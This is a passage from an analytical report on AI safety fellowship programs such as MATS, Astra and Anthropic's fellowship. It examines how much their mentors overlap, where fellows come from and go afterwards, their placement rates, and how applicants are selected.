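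Good mentors could still be scarce. MATS's advisers evidently doubted many of the mentor applicants, although their ratings may partly reflect taste. Some able supervisors are outside the network, such as the senior economists and physicists in the UK's Alignment Project, but they may know little about language models, and most have students of their own. A program can also get more mentors by accepting less experienced ones, as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI does for its interns.

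A company's mentors normally come from its own staff, so Anthropic's expected overlap with MATS depends on how many of its employees could supervise a safety project and what fraction of them have taught in MATS. At least 17 people who have worked at Anthropic or been on its mentor lists have also been on MATS's: the 13 in the megastream, plus Hubinger, Panickssery, Warr and Andi Peng. Suppose Anthropic had 23 suitable supervisors in all. If it picked 12 at random, the expected overlap would be 17 ÷ 23, or 74%, almost exactly the 75% on the May list. If it had 68, the expected overlap would be only 25%, a third of the actual figure. Anthropic hasn't published the number of suitable supervisors, and without it we can't tell whether the 75% reflects a preference for people from MATS.

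The mentors' biographies offer mixed evidence of a common lineage. Nina Panickssery is the clearest case for it. She was a MATS fellow under Hubinger in summer 2023, wrote a paper there on steering a language model by altering its internal activity, joined Anthropic, and later became a MATS mentor. She and Hubinger were both on the mentor list for Anthropic's pilot. Fabien Roger came to Anthropic from Redwood Research, where he could have acquired his skills without much involvement in fellowships.

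None of the 11 short biographies in MATS's current Anthropic stream mentions a MATS or Astra fellowship. Carlini came from Google DeepMind, and Stephen McAleer came from OpenAI after a postdoc at Carnegie Mellon. Bricken did a doctorate in systems biology at Harvard, and Jack Lindsey studied theoretical neuroscience at Columbia. Bowman is on leave from New York University. Some may have left out an early fellowship, but as a group they look like people a leading AI company would hire without one. They probably teach in MATS because their colleagues do.

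Asa Cooper Stickland is one example of a mentor who kept his tie to MATS after changing employers. In winter 2023–24 he mentored as part of Bowman's research group at New York University, and he now works for UK AISI and mentors in its MATS stream. This may reflect the programs' common origins, or he may be one of the few people in London with the right experience.

The two explanations are hard to separate, as a 2023 dispute about Astra shows. Readers of *Apply to the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program and Astra Fellowship* complained that most of Astra's advisers seemed to think about alignment much as the researcher Paul Christiano did. One reader named four researchers with other approaches, including the mathematician David Dalrymple, but admitted that very few such people existed and that they might not have been free. Dalrymple was a MATS mentor that winter, so he was willing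 to take fellows, but he may have had no time for a second program, or Constellation may never have asked him.

Anthropic itself seems to be the main link. It hired safety researchers from many places, sent a group of them to teach in MATS, and used much the same group for its own fellowship. People from the older network played a part, and Hubinger and Perez were teaching in MATS before Anthropic had a program. But the lists don't support the stronger claim that MATS supplied most of Anthropic's mentors.

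The MATS and Anthropic programs differ in their screening and pay, but they offer many of the same supervisors for safety research. An applicant who does badly in a MATS interview with one of them could meet the same person again when applying to Anthropic.

### What the lists leave out

Anthropic calls the people on its lists "potential" mentors and said in March that there were others. Some listed mentors may take no fellows in a given round. Constellation said in 2023 that a few of Astra's advisers had chosen not to appear on its website. An unlisted mentor could raise or lower the overlap share, and with only 12 names on the list, each one changes it by about eight percentage points.

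A list also gives every mentor the same weight, although some take far more fellows than others. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, as many as were in the program's summer 2023 cohort. In winter 2024–25, the typical MATS fellow shared a mentor with two others.

A better measure would be the share of all fellows in the lab's program who were supervised by shared mentors. If each of Anthropic's nine shared mentors took one fellow and each of the other three took five, only 9 of 24 fellows, or 38%, would have a mentor from the MATS lists. If the shared mentors took five each and the others took one, it would be 45 of 48, or 94%. The published mentor list and its 75% overlap would be the same in both cases. Anthropic could resolve this by publishing how many fellows each mentor supervised. Much of this could also be worked out from the author lists of the fellows'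 papers, at least for the roughly two-thirds of fellows who have published.

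## Career records of fellows before and after

Career records partly show where fellows came from, because many people list earlier programs and later jobs in public profiles. The largest published collection covers 647 people from nine fellowships, and about one in eight of them listed an earlier fellowship. None of the nine is run by a company or government, and nobody appears to have published a similar count for Anthropic's fellows. More is known about where fellows go afterwards, and many end up at the same few employers whichever program they attended.

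### The study of 647 profiles

Christopher Clay went through LinkedIn profiles by hand for *Where do AI safety fellows go?* He chose nine "late-stage" programs, meaning ones he believed could lead directly to a job: MATS, GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, Talos, Tarbell, Apart, IAPS and PIBBSS. Most focus on research, while Talos and Tarbell emphasize job placement more. Clay included current participants as well as alumni, and recorded whether each person had done another fellowship before or after the one he was studying.

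He found that 139 people, or 21.5%, had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, which implies that 13 had done both.

| Program | Profiles | Did another fellowship | Did one before | Did one after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 21.5% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| MATS | 218 | 20.6% | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 20.3% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 29.8% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
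| Talos | 62 | 32.3% | 17.7% | 19.4% |

ERA fellows were about twice as likely to do another fellowship afterwards as to have done one before, while the reverse was true for MATS fellows. Clay concluded that ERA feeds other programs, which surprised him because he considered it about as competitive as most of them. Constellation's 2026 call for applications to Astra fits his conclusion, since it listed ERA as an example of where applicants could get earlier exposure to AI safety.

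The figures for how many fellows later did another fellowship are probably too low, because current participants haven't had time to do one. This matters most for programs that have grown quickly, such as MATS, so some of the difference between MATS and ERA may come from the number of recent fellows in each group.

The most common direct moves were between MATS and SPAR, a part-time research program, and between GovAI and ERA, with thirteen people in each case. Nine people had moved between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA, a technical training course. Nine had moved between GovAI and IAPS, and seven between GovAI and Talos. Technical and policy fellows therefore seem to follow largely separate paths, although six people had moved between MATS and ERA.

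These link counts don't fit the rest of the data very well. Clay recorded nine links between GovAI and IAPS, but found only 12 IAPS fellows, four of whom had done another fellowship. He may have picked up some links from the GovAI profiles of people missing from his IAPS list. The counts are a reasonable guide to which programs are closely connected, but not to how many people moved between them.

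Clay thought it inefficient for more than a tenth of fellows to do another late-stage program. One reader compared this to students doing several internships before they graduate, and said that about 10% of each MATS cohort had already done MATS. Another wondered how many people return for the money rather than the mentorship and would be better served by a grant. If many do, some of the movement between fellowships results from how the field pays junior researchers, not from organizers passing people along.

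### How many fellows were newcomers

Only 12.4% of the people in the study had done an earlier AI safety fellowship, which Clay took as a sign that the programs mostly recruit from outside the usual sequence of fellowships. But he warned that people are much less likely to list junior, less competitive programs on LinkedIn. Someone with a job at a leading lab may see little reason to mention a part-time course from three years ago.

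The effect of these omissions depends on how many people leave an earlier program out:

true share = observed share ÷ fraction of people who list the earlier program

If only half of those with an earlier fellowship listed it, the true share would be about 25%. The table shows the share for other listing rates. All of these rates are assumptions for illustration, because nobody has measured them.

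| Fraction who list the earlier program | True share, all nine programs | True share, MATS |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12% | 15% |
| Three-quarters | 17% | 20% |
| Half | 25% | 30% |
| One-third | 37% | 45% |

Even in the last row, most fellows hadn't done an earlier program, so Clay's conclusion holds even with fairly heavy underreporting. In that case, though, nearly half of MATS fellows would have come from another program.

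Missing profiles could bias the results in the other direction. Clay estimated that his data covered a third to a half of all alumni. One reader pointed out that Clay had found 218 people from MATS, while the program claimed 446 alumni, and suspected that those who had left the field no longer mentioned it. If people who still list MATS are more committed to AI safety and more likely to have done several programs, the study overstates how common repeat fellowships are.

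A bigger problem with using the 12.4% as evidence of independence is that Clay counted only fellowships and similar programs, and a person can know the field well without having done one. Someone who ran an EA student group, took a reading course and then worked for a nonprofit funded by Coefficient Giving would count as a newcomer in his data. The first MATS scholars came from a reading course, and most of them would probably have counted as newcomers too. The study can therefore show how often people repeat fellowships but not how many fellows had no earlier ties to the network.

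MATS could have produced better figures from its own application forms, since applicants have more reason to mention a junior program to a fellowship than to a future employer. For summer 2026, it asked applicants about earlier research programs and courses. But MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains that a fault in the form swapped the follow-up questions, so people who said they had done a research program saw the questions about courses, and vice versa. The details are therefore unreliable except for applicants who selected both, who are not typical.

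### The missing count for Anthropic's fellows

The share of Anthropic's fellows who had already done MATS, ARENA, SPAR or Astra is unknown. A similar count for them would be more useful here than any of Clay's figures. If half had done one of those programs, Anthropic's fellowship would mostly be a later step on the older route, but if only a tenth had, it would look much more like a separate route.

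Anyone could start tallying fellows' careers before and after the fellowship, because Anthropic credits some fellows by name. In one posting, for example, it named Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski as the fellows behind its open-source tools for tracing how a model reaches an answer.

A sample taken from fellows' papers would leave out the roughly one-third of fellows who haven't published. People with earlier research training may be more likely to publish, so the sample could make fellows look more experienced than they are. A researcher would also need a separate category for people whose biographies don't give enough detail, because counting missing information as a "no" would repeat the problem in Clay's data.

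A check of 40 biographies is also too small to do much more than rule out extreme answers in either direction. Suppose a researcher found that 8 of the 40 (20%) mentioned an earlier program. Even if the 40 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10% to 35%. That range includes the 15% Clay found for MATS, so the researcher couldn't tell whether Anthropic's fellows were more likely than MATS's to have attended such a program.

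The careers of Anthropic's permanent staff are easier to follow, and they show that the company hired from MATS before it had a fellowship. Nina Panickssery and Johannes Treutlein are two examples. Treutlein was a MATS fellow in summer 2022 under Evan Hubinger, who hadn't yet joined Anthropic. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, Treutlein then started a doctorate at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. A third alumnus, Dan Valentine, is on the company's technical staff.

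A single label rarely fits a fellow's career. Treutlein, for example, could count as a MATS alumnus, a Berkeley doctoral student or an Anthropic employee, depending on when someone looked him up. His MATS mentor also joined Anthropic, but it is unclear from Treutlein's biography whether that helped him get the job.

Some Anthropic fellows also meet people from the older network during the program. Anthropic lists Owain Evans of Truthful AI as a mentor on one of the fellows' projects. A fellow with no earlier ties could therefore finish with a recommendation from someone well known in that network. Someone studying the fellow's career a few years later might wrongly assume that the contact came before the fellowship and led to it.

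### How many fellows Anthropic hires

Anthropic has published three figures on hiring, which don't show a trend because they cover different cohorts and outcomes. It first reported that over 40% of its first cohort had joined the company full-time. In May 2026, it told applicants that 25–50% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer. It now reports that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts have joined to work full-time on AI safety.

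The fall from 40% to 35% may not reflect a real change, because the first figure covers a very small group. If the pilot had the planned 10 to 15 people, "over 40%" means about five to seven people, and one more or one fewer would have changed the figure by seven to ten percentage points. The latest figure covers several cohorts, some of them much larger.

The middle figure measures offers rather than hires, and fellows can turn offers down. A company could make offers to half of a cohort and hire only a third of it. The figure is also a range, probably because the rate differed between cohorts. The latest figure covers people who joined to work on AI safety, and it isn't clear whether it would include someone hired for other work.

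The percentages are also hard to turn into a number of people. Thirty-five percent of 200 is 70, but the "more than 200" fellows Anthropic reports may include some who haven't finished. If the most recent cohorts were large, the number hired could be well below 70.

Anthropic doesn't guarantee fellows a job, but it looks for people who would be interested in a full-time role at the company, so it partly selects those who would accept one. Someone who hoped to go into government might be less likely to apply or to get in. Because the program also serves as a long job interview, one would expect a high hiring rate, and that rate doesn't show whether the people hired were new to the field.

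Anthropic's 35% counts only fellows who took jobs at Anthropic, so it isn't comparable with the much higher figures from Astra and MATS, which count jobs at any employer. Anthropic says it has helped many more fellows go on to safety work elsewhere, but gives no number.

### Placement figures from Astra and MATS

Constellation's figure of over 80% covers only Astra's first cohort, which had about 20 places, so that would be 16 or more people. Constellation names Redwood Research, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, UK AISI and US CAISI among their employers. Many of these organizations also supply Astra's mentors, and Constellation says it expects many fellows to join organizations that take part in the program. Michael Chen, for example, worked with METR as a fellow and joined its policy team straight afterwards.

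In its latest call, MATS counts 631 alumni and says that 75% of those who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security. About 10% have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active. On its home page, MATS gives the 75% figure without the cutoff date, so a reader could easily assume it covers all 631 alumni.

| Figure | People counted | What they had done |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, over 40% | First cohort | Joined Anthropic full-time |
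| Anthropic, 25–50% | Previous cohorts | Received a full-time offer from Anthropic |
| Anthropic, over 35% | Past cohorts | Joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety |
| Astra, over 80% | First cohort | Worked full-time in AI safety for any employer |
| MATS, 78% | 72 people who answered a survey in 2024 | Worked or interned in alignment or control, or did independent research |
| MATS, 80% | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | Worked in AI safety or security |
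| MATS, 75% | Alumni who graduated before 2026 | Worked in AI safety or security |

The 80% figure comes from *Apply to MATS 9.0*. The later figure adds everyone who graduated in 2025, so the lower percentage could mean that recent graduates found it harder to get work, that they had less time to look, or that some earlier alumni had left the field. MATS could show which by publishing each cohort's rate after the same number of months.

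In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 46% responded, so the results could depend heavily on who answered. Of those who responded, 49% were working or interning in alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. The headline figure of 78% combines these two groups, so more than a third of the people it counts had no employer in the field.

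If the 72 respondents were 46% of all alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and about 56 of them had told MATS they were working on alignment. The true rate could then have been anywhere from 36%, if none of the alumni who didn't respond had stayed in the field, to 90%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but people with good news tend to answer surveys like this one. MATS knew the data were incomplete and said it was separately looking up where each alumnus had gone. Its later figures may be based on that work, which would make them more reliable than the survey.

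MATS's survey from the third quarter of 2025 had the same weakness. In an unsigned analysis, MATS tabulated 106 respondents by cohort. Weighted by cohort size, about 95% of them worked for an AI safety organization and about 81% for a frontier lab. The groups can overlap, but the 81% figure looks too high to be right, and the analyst's own summary put the share at safety organizations at only 50–80% or more. In the project's overview, MATS (2026) warned that the survey attracts successful alumni and that its results are best read as an upper limit.

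Clay also estimated that about 80% of the alumni in his study were still in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. He made the estimate quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgment of what counted as safety work, and he called the result directional. Its closeness to MATS's figure is reassuring, but both estimates could be too high if people who leave the field also delete the fellowship from their profiles.

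### Why shared employers don't prove shared origins

Anthropic has hired alumni of its own fellowship, Astra and MATS, and Astra and MATS alumni also work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, METR and UK AISI. Few organizations hire AI safety researchers, so programs that train people for this work will send them to much the same places, even if they admit completely different people. The overlap therefore doesn't by itself show that the programs belong to one network.

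We need to know what fellows did before they entered to learn where they came from, because where they work later doesn't reliably show their background. Two groups of fellows with nothing in common on their first day could share an office five years later, and two people from the same EA student group could end up at organizations that have no contact with each other.

A fellowship also creates new ties. In the 2024 survey, 63% of MATS alumni had met a research collaborator through the program, and 54% had met a mentor or adviser. One wrote to MATS that they were now "much more 'in the alignment world'" than they would otherwise have been. A physicist who came to MATS knowing nobody could be advising new applicants and writing references within two years, and their career record would then look like a longtime insider's.

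In MATS's alumni survey, 15% of respondents said they hadn't made any of the kinds of connection it listed, and one said the program had left them feeling they had no place in the AI safety community. People like that may also be the least likely to answer a survey or keep the fellowship on their profile.

### Alumni at government institutes

Joseph Bloom, who leads the Model Transparency team at UK AISI, was a MATS fellow under Neel Nanda. MATS quotes him recommending the program as the best way to learn quickly and build a network in AI safety. His team named MATS in its job advertisement. This may simply reflect what has worked for the team, but a leader who was a fellow himself can readily see the program's value and may find other backgrounds harder to judge.

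Jay Bailey, another MATS alumnus, used to work at UK AISI. Martín Soto, a former Astra fellow, and Asa Cooper Stickland, from MATS, are on its technical staff. Counting Bloom, who reached a senior post, at least four people from the older programs have held technical posts in the British government. The share of the staff who came from these programs is unknown because nobody has published the backgrounds of the rest.

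There is less public evidence about US CAISI. Constellation lists it as an employer of people from Astra's first cohort, but doesn't say how many went there or what they do. MATS doesn't name the center among the alumni employers on its home page, but that list is incomplete. The public record supports only the claim that at least one person has probably moved from an EA-founded fellowship to the center.

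### What employers said about fellowships

In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, drawn from companies, nonprofits, think tanks, funders and government bodies. They described a field with plenty of promising junior researchers and too few senior people to supervise them. Organizations short of supervisors can't risk hiring someone who might need a lot of help, so they look for people who can work well almost at once.

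These employers gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate or hearing from a trusted colleague who had, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. They relied heavily on detailed assessments from safety researchers they knew but gave little weight to professors' letters because, as one employer put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Fellowships are useful to them largely because a mentor can watch someone work for months and then report on it.

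This gives newcomers a good reason to do a fellowship, whoever runs it, and puts people on the academic route at a disadvantage. MATS alumni seem to value contacts. In MATS's 2025 survey, 24 said they had benefited from professional connections and 21 from a mentor's reference, but 32 named better research or technical skills. The analyst's claim that skills came up less often than connections and credentials is true only if one adds several answers together.

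An employer that runs its own fellowship can hire fellows without outside references because its staff have seen their work. Anthropic's researchers, for example, spend four months with each fellow. A newcomer who gets into the program can therefore earn a job offer without anyone in the older network vouching for them, although references may have helped decide who got in.

#### Hiring from inside the company

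Fellowships matter less for some safety jobs at AI companies. The interviewees distinguished researching new safety methods from building them into products. The latter requires experienced software engineers, because a change that makes a model refuse more harmful requests mustn't make it worse at coding or following instructions. This work is also difficult to study from outside a company.

For these jobs, the companies mostly hire their own engineers, who already know the systems. Outside fellows have a better chance in safety research, especially if they have a particular skill such as testing language models. Internal hiring may be one of the more independent routes into the field. An engineer who joined a company to work on search or payments could move to safety several years later without having heard of MATS. These engineers don't appear in any fellowship's alumni figures, and the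 interviews don't include an estimate of their number.

The employers wanted fellows to practice on large shared codebases, which would narrow the gap between the two groups. Anthropic's program offers little of this practice because its fellows mainly use public tools and open models. A fellow could write a strong paper there without gaining any experience with the company's own systems.

#### How long a trial should last

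Some employers told MATS that three months was often too short to tell whether a researcher could work independently or only did well under close supervision. Others wanted trials of about four weeks, used only to decide whom to hire. They thought this would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

A longer fellowship would probably favor late starters, who need time to catch up, while a four-week trial would probably favor applicants who already have the skills. But if short trials let employers see many more people, they could take a chance on candidates without a reference from someone they know. That would depend on whether employers gave the extra places to those candidates or to more people from the same programs.

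Policy employers found that many technically strong candidates didn't understand how government institutions work, and they valued time in a congressional office, agency or think tank more than a separate research project. For people who want government policy jobs, this favors placements such as Horizon's over research fellowships. Teichman conducted fewer interviews on policy, so his findings there are less certain.

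MATS chose the organizations and has an interest in hearing that fellowships are valuable. Teichman described his report as a synthesis of impressions and didn't say how many people held each view. One reader asked whether the predictions in a 2024 MATS report had come true, and was told that nobody had formally checked but that they seemed to have been right in direction.

The employers also expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI systems take over more of it, and to place more value on choosing good research questions. Experienced engineers already got more out of AI coding tools than beginners, who often accepted poor code without noticing. If that continues, a fellowship's past placement rate will be a poor guide to its next cohort's prospects, and newcomers without a research record may find it harder to get started by any route.

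## Who applies and what selectors reward

None of the company or government programs appears to have published a survey of its applicants' ties to effective altruism, so there is no direct evidence on whether these programs attract different people from the older fellowships. MATS has much better data, but on what selectors reward rather than what applicants believe. In summer 2026, MATS mentors were more than twice as likely to rank applicants with a referee from an AI safety organization as those without one, though about three-quarters of the applicants they ranked had no such referee.

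### What programs ask and where they advertise

MATS asked applicants for summer 2026 what kinds of AI safety activity they had done and for how long. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* covers 2,203 applicants, of whom 1,235 gave a length of time that the analyst could convert into years. The number with some experience is uncertain because the analyst dropped long answers. The questions covered courses, research programs and organizations, and none of the results concern EA groups or conferences. An applicant who had led an EA student group for four years could therefore look much like one who had taken an online safety course at work.

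The published results of MATS's 2024 and 2025 alumni surveys cover careers and what alumni gained from the program, but not involvement in effective altruism.

Outside researchers haven't filled this gap either. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an evaluation specialist new to the field audited 17 programs, including MATS, Astra and Anthropic's fellowship, and complained that the field pays for training on this scale without knowing whether it works. Surveying applicants' backgrounds would be simpler than evaluating the training, but the survey would have to include rejected applicants. Otherwise, a finding that 30% of fellows had been in EA groups wouldn't show whether selectors favored such people or whether 30% of applicants had been in EA groups too.

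The programs are hard to tell apart by where they are advertised. The EA opportunities board lists OpenAI's *Safety Fellowship*, but universities also advertise company programs to their students, as the University of Chicago does with the *Anthropic Fellows Program*. MATS advertised its summer 2026 program on an academic mailing list for people who study language data. The link in that notice included a tag naming the list, so MATS can presumably count the applicants who came from it. If it tags its other notices too, it could publish how many applicants and fellows came through EA channels and through universities.

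### Acceptance rates

MATS has become harder to get into since Kidd put its acceptance rate at about 15%. Its advice to applicants now gives a rate of 4–7%. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 5.7% for summer 2026.

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors' review | 804 | 36.5% |
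| Got at least a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Appeared on a stream's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model did much of the early screening, removing applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard and scoring the rest against written criteria. About 1,400 people, two-thirds of those who didn't get an offer, dropped out before the mentors' review. Automated scoring makes it harder for a reviewer to help a friend's student. But the criteria gave more credit for research close to the subjects of the chosen streams, which favors people who have already gotten into safety research.

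Competition has grown mainly because more people apply. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 878 completed applications for winter 2024–25 and 2,210 for summer 2026. The number of fellows rose more slowly, from 77 to a planned 120, so the number of fellows per 100 applications fell from about nine to about five.

Anthropic and OpenAI don't seem to have published acceptance rates. Constellation's reviewers may have had more than 10,000 applications to read, but it isn't clear which programs that figure covers. Most figures for smaller programs are hearsay. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, the pseudonymous blogger yeedrag (2025), who was an applicant, put the acceptance rate at around 18% for SPAR, which is unpaid and online, and about 1% for ERA.

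### Stated criteria compared

The programs mostly ask for similar abilities but differ in what they ask about motivation.

| Program | Motivation | Ability and knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, safety and security | Reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and interest in a full-time job at the company | Strong technical background and fluent Python |
| Anthropic, reinforcement learning and machine learning systems | Catastrophic risk not listed | Strong Python |
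| OpenAI | Interest in safety questions | Research ability, technical judgment and execution |
| Astra, January 2026 | Reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and a wish to work full-time in safety or start an organization | Relevant technical or subject experience, plus strong familiarity with catastrophic risks for the strategy stream |
| MATS | Commitment to alignment, security and responsible governance | A research record or skills suited to the stream, and familiarity with models of AI risk |
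| UK AISI's larger stream in MATS | A "mission-driven mindset" and curiosity about policy | Hands-on experience with language models and strong machine learning skills |

In March 2026, when Anthropic was recruiting fellows only for safety and security, it put motivation to reduce catastrophic risks first on its list of what makes a good fit. It doesn't list this for the reinforcement learning or machine learning systems tracks. USC Viterbi told students they needed an interest in Anthropic's mission of reducing catastrophic consequences from AI and then listed all the tracks, so some applicants may have assumed the criterion applied to everyone. Reviewers can also judge motivation without a formal criterion. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, applicants have to explain why their chosen research area interests them.

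OpenAI wrote that it wanted people interested in safety questions about existing and future systems. It didn't ask applicants to be motivated by concern about catastrophe, and it listed privacy and ethics among its priorities. By these criteria, a researcher who cares about data leaks but thinks talk of human extinction is overblown would be a better fit for OpenAI's program than for Astra.

OpenAI and Anthropic use some of the same wording in their instructions to applicants. Dawan Africa's *OpenAI announces safety fellowship to advance AI alignment and robustness* quotes OpenAI's application form: "You don't need a PhD, prior ML experience, or published papers." Anthropic uses the same sentence on its page. Both companies then list physics, mathematics, computer science and cybersecurity, in that order, as backgrounds of successful fellows. OpenAI had no fellows yet, so its form refers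 to people in "similar fellowships". Constellation, which works with both companies, may have adapted one company's text for the other, or OpenAI may have copied Anthropic's posting. Either way, the shared wording suggests that OpenAI didn't design its recruiting from scratch.

A program can accept people without publications and still choose mostly people who have them. Anthropic and Constellation both describe previous safety experience as optional, but neither publishes the share of successful applicants who lacked it.

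### Worldview or interest in the work

A criterion about catastrophic risk could be an ordinary job requirement rather than a test of applicants' philosophy, much as a hospital might ask nurses to care about patients. A mentor with four months to produce a paper needs someone who will stay interested when experiments fail. Anthropic's criteria fit this reading, because the company includes this motivation for safety work but omits it for two engineering workstreams. Its 2024 pilot also set a low bar by accepting interest in safe AI as an alternative to commitment.

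But people who want to reduce catastrophic risks from AI must believe that those risks are real and serious enough to spend a career on. Some good computer scientists don't believe that, though they could still be skilled at finding flaws in models, enjoy the work and want to make software more reliable. If applicants are honest, the criterion works as a test of belief. It doesn't test loyalty to effective altruism, since a former army officer worried about biological weapons could easily meet it.

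MATS goes further than the companies by telling applicants that it wants genuine commitment, "not just a general career in AI", and that they should already be familiar with models of AI risk. It explains that donors fund it to reduce catastrophic risk, so training someone who then makes AI models more powerful would defeat the purpose. That concern is reasonable for a charity, but the advice also disadvantages newcomers who haven't learned how people in the field think.

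MATS asked applicants to rank a set of AI risks and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering. Mentors later ranked 3.8% of the applicants in the lowest fifth of scores and 15.1% of those in the highest fifth.

| Fifth of applicants by score | Average score | Share whom mentors ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Third | 69.7 | 8.4% |
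| Fourth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest | 94.8 | 15.1% |

This score comes closer to measuring a worldview than anything else a fellowship has published, because an enthusiastic, skilled applicant could still put the risks in a different order. But it may also reflect general ability or reading, and an applicant could learn the expected order from a course without believing it. Mentors still ranked about 17 people from the lowest fifth, so a poor match didn't rule anyone out.

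The number of kinds of safety activity an applicant had done was a much weaker predictor of being ranked than the ordering of risks. The analyst compared predictors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen ranked applicant scores higher than a randomly chosen unranked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was about 0.65 for the ordering of risks but only 0.53 for the number of kinds of activity. This is mildly encouraging for outsiders, because a long list of programs doesn't seem to help much by itself. But the count treats a weekend course and a year of research as equal, so it could easily miss the effect of serious experience.

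### References and MATS's rankings

Applicants to MATS could name two referees. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* sorts the referees by where they worked and compares the applicants' results.

| Applicant had a referee from | Applicants | Share whom mentors ranked | Share ranked among all other applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI safety organization | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% |
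| University AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% |
| A government or policy organization | 147 | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| The AI industry | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| Another industry | 296 | 4.4% | 9.2% |

The source has serious weaknesses. It is an unsigned analysis on a bare web page, generated on 10 May 2026, and an AI tool classified the referees. An Anthropic safety researcher could count as industry and a professor at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI as academia, so the categories don't reliably separate insiders from outsiders. Some of the written conclusions also contradict the tables. The analyst wrote that government referees were associated with lower rankings, but the table shows higher ones. The analyst also wrote that the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree had grown, but it fell from 44% to 35% over five cohorts.

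The analyst's totals for the cohort, about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, are credible because they match the numbers MATS published. MATS doesn't seem to have put the comparison of referees in a signed report. In its advice to applicants, it says only that the strongest candidates have credible references.

#### What the gap could mean

Part of the gap comes from the 412 applicants who had no classified referee. Many of them had probably dropped out before MATS collected references, and mentors ranked only three of them. Excluding this group, mentors ranked 8.9% of the applicants who lacked a referee from a safety organization, still less than half of 19.6%.

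The rest is harder to explain because any of several causes could produce the same numbers. People usually get a referee at a safety organization by working with someone there. That work may have taught them relevant skills and given them a paper to show. It also gives them a contact whose judgment a mentor may trust. Or an earlier program may have picked them because they were already talented.

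The gap could be this large even if mentors never read a reference. Suppose, as a made-up example, that they ranked 25% of applicants with solid safety research experience and 6% of everyone else. If 70% of the applicants with a safety referee had that experience, but only 6% of the others did, mentors would rank about 19% of the first group and 7% of the second, which almost exactly matches the actual rates.

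The analyst also looked separately at 791 applicants for empirical research who had reached the mentors' review. Having a safety referee had an AUC of 0.568 in this group. For a yes-or-no trait, the measure converts directly into a difference:

AUC = ½ + ½ × (share of ranked applicants with the trait − share of unranked applicants with it)

Ranked applicants were about 14 percentage points more likely than unranked ones to have a safety referee. Among all 2,203 applicants, the difference was about 16 points. The difference hardly shrank after the early screening, so most of the association seems to arise when mentors choose. Mentors could see both the references and the applicant's experience at that stage. The analyst's statistical model included only the type and number of referees, so it can't separate the effect of the references from that of experience.

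To test whether an applicant's referees affect selection, MATS would have to compare applicants with similar research records and test scores but different referees. It could also hide the referees' names and employers from some reviewers and see whether the rankings changed.

#### Whether those fellows did better

MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* has mentor ratings for 86 fellows from the previous cohort. The 32 with a referee from a safety organization averaged 7.65 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the other 54. If mentors had lowered their standards for applicants with familiar referees, those fellows would probably have done worse in the program. This is weak evidence against favoritism, since the mentors had also chosen the fellows they rated and may have been generous to people they expected to do well.

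The analyst also had central reviewers' application scores for 59 of the fellows. Those scores explained 18.3% of the variation in mentors' ratings, and adding whether the fellow had a safety referee did not change that figure. The scores apparently already reflected anything about later performance that could be predicted from the referee's employer.

Such referees may still be useful in choosing among applicants. Everyone in this group had already been selected, and people admitted without a safety referee may have had some other unusual strength. The association could then disappear among fellows even if it existed among applicants. The sample is also too small to detect a modest effect.

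Applicants with a referee from a university AI or machine learning department did better than average in the summer 2026 rankings, but fellows in the previous cohort with such a referee got lower ratings than the rest, 7.18 against 7.67. The employers interviewed for MATS had said they gave little weight to professors' letters. The ratings may support their view, although a difference of half a point among 86 people could be chance.

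### Applicants' own accounts

When a program accepts about one applicant in eighteen, it makes sense to apply to several. One applicant, yeedrag, applied to seven, including MATS, Astra, ERA and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and spent about 60 hours on the applications. Astra let yeedrag reuse the references and coding test score from the MATS application.

For Astra, yeedrag also had five hours to form hypotheses about an assigned topic, run experiments and prepare a presentation. Redwood Research and UK AISI each set a written test through Astra, so the British government's researchers have screened applicants through at least two EA-founded programs. Yeedrag accepted an offer from Astra that came after an interview with a Google DeepMind researcher.

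MATS had rejected yeedrag despite a perfect coding score. The two programs shared some application materials but reached different decisions, so an applicant rejected by one may still be accepted by the other. In the unsigned analysis of three cohorts, MATS found that coding scores predicted who got in but not how mentors later rated them.

Neither of yeedrag's referees came from an AI safety organization. One was a manager at an insurance company, and the other was a professor who had supervised a paper on another subject. But yeedrag had some ties to the field. The work at the insurer involved testing AI models for weaknesses, SPAR had already offered yeedrag a place, and Astra appealed partly as a chance to "return to Constellation".

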